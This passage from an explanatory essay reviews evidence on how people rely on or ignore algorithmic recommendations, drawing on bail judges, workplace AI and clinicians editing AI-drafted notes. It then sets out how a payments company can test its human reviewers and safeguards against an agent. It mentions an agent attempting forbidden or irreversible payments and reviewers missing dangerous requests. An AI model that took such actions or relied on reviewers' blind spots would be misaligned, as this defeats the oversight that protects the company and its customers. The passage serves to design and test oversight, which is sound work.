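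Reliance can also fall with experience. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, law professor Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases, found that the law changed how judges set bail, but the changes faded as judges returned to old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. This is the opposite of growing complacency, and it happened over years rather than weeks.

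Judges who reject a risk assessment tool's recommendations are not necessarily checking its assessments carefully. A judge who ignores every recommendation rejects the good ones along with the bad. Averages can also hide large differences between judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

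These judges and caseworkers can reject a risk score without creating much work, but when an overseer rejects work an agent has already done, somebody has more to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that most research on over-reliance concerns tasks whose answer people could in principle know, such as diagnosing a fault, while most research on people ignoring algorithms concerns predictions about the future. Reviewing an agent's code is more like diagnosing a fault, so studies of pilots are probably a better guide to it than studies of bail decisions.

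### Who has the final say

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who used AI at work in health care, finance and management. The clinicians made the final decision themselves, but the bankers had to explain an automated system's loan refusals, which they had little or no power to change. Because of this, the number of errors these bankers notice would be a poor measure of how many customers get a wrong answer.

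In the management cases, workers could depart from the AI's recommendation but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". But a worker at a chain whose AI assigns staff to stations said employees followed the system for a while after someone came to check on them, then went back to doing as they liked. A short study at that workplace could find either obedience or disregard, depending on the week. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people, which is enough to show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are.

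People may keep checking an AI's work when they are answerable for the result. Doctors increasingly use AI that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians edited most drafts before signing them, and that those who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported putting more effort into corrections. Some edits only made a note shorter or easier to read, so a high editing rate doesn't mean clinicians caught most of the errors.

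### How a deployer can decide whether a result applies

A company will often have to rely on evidence from other fields, especially if its agent can change the systems it works on. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They found fairly strong evidence about agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change a live system. They separately label evidence borrowed from other fields, so that readers don't mistake a sensible principle for one that has been tested on such agents.

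The payments company could use the following procedure before it relies on a published result.

1. Decide which claim the decision needs. To work out how many reviewers to hire, the company needs the size of an effect. To justify blocking irreversible payments, it may only need to know that reviewers can miss dangerous requests.
2. Check what the researchers measured, and on whom. A rise in approvals isn't a rise in missed errors, and a result about drivers or judges is borrowed evidence.
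3. Compare the two settings on error frequency, ease of verification, stakes, reversibility, speed of feedback, expertise, workload, who bears the loss, and the agent's version. Note whether each difference would probably make the effect larger or smaller, or reverse it. If that is unclear for the important differences, use the study only as evidence that a mechanism exists.
4. If the study gives separate results for different kinds of task, reweight them using the company's own errors and losses.
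5. Work out whether the answer would change the decision. If a safeguard is worth its cost at both the smallest and the largest plausible effect, adopt it without waiting for better evidence.
6. Otherwise, run a local test. Plant errors in the work of the current agent, measure how many the company's own reviewers catch, and repeat the test several months later.

If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors at the start, the company needs to plant about 140 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall to 78%, it needs about 6,500 in each period. It could therefore check the invented study's 15-point effect on low-stakes tasks, but probably not the 2-point effect on high-stakes ones.

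For high-stakes tasks, testing the safeguards directly would be better. Staff could have the agent attempt each forbidden action in a copy of the payment system and confirm that the system blocks it. They should repeat this whenever the agent or its permissions change, because a block that worked before may not cover a new tool.
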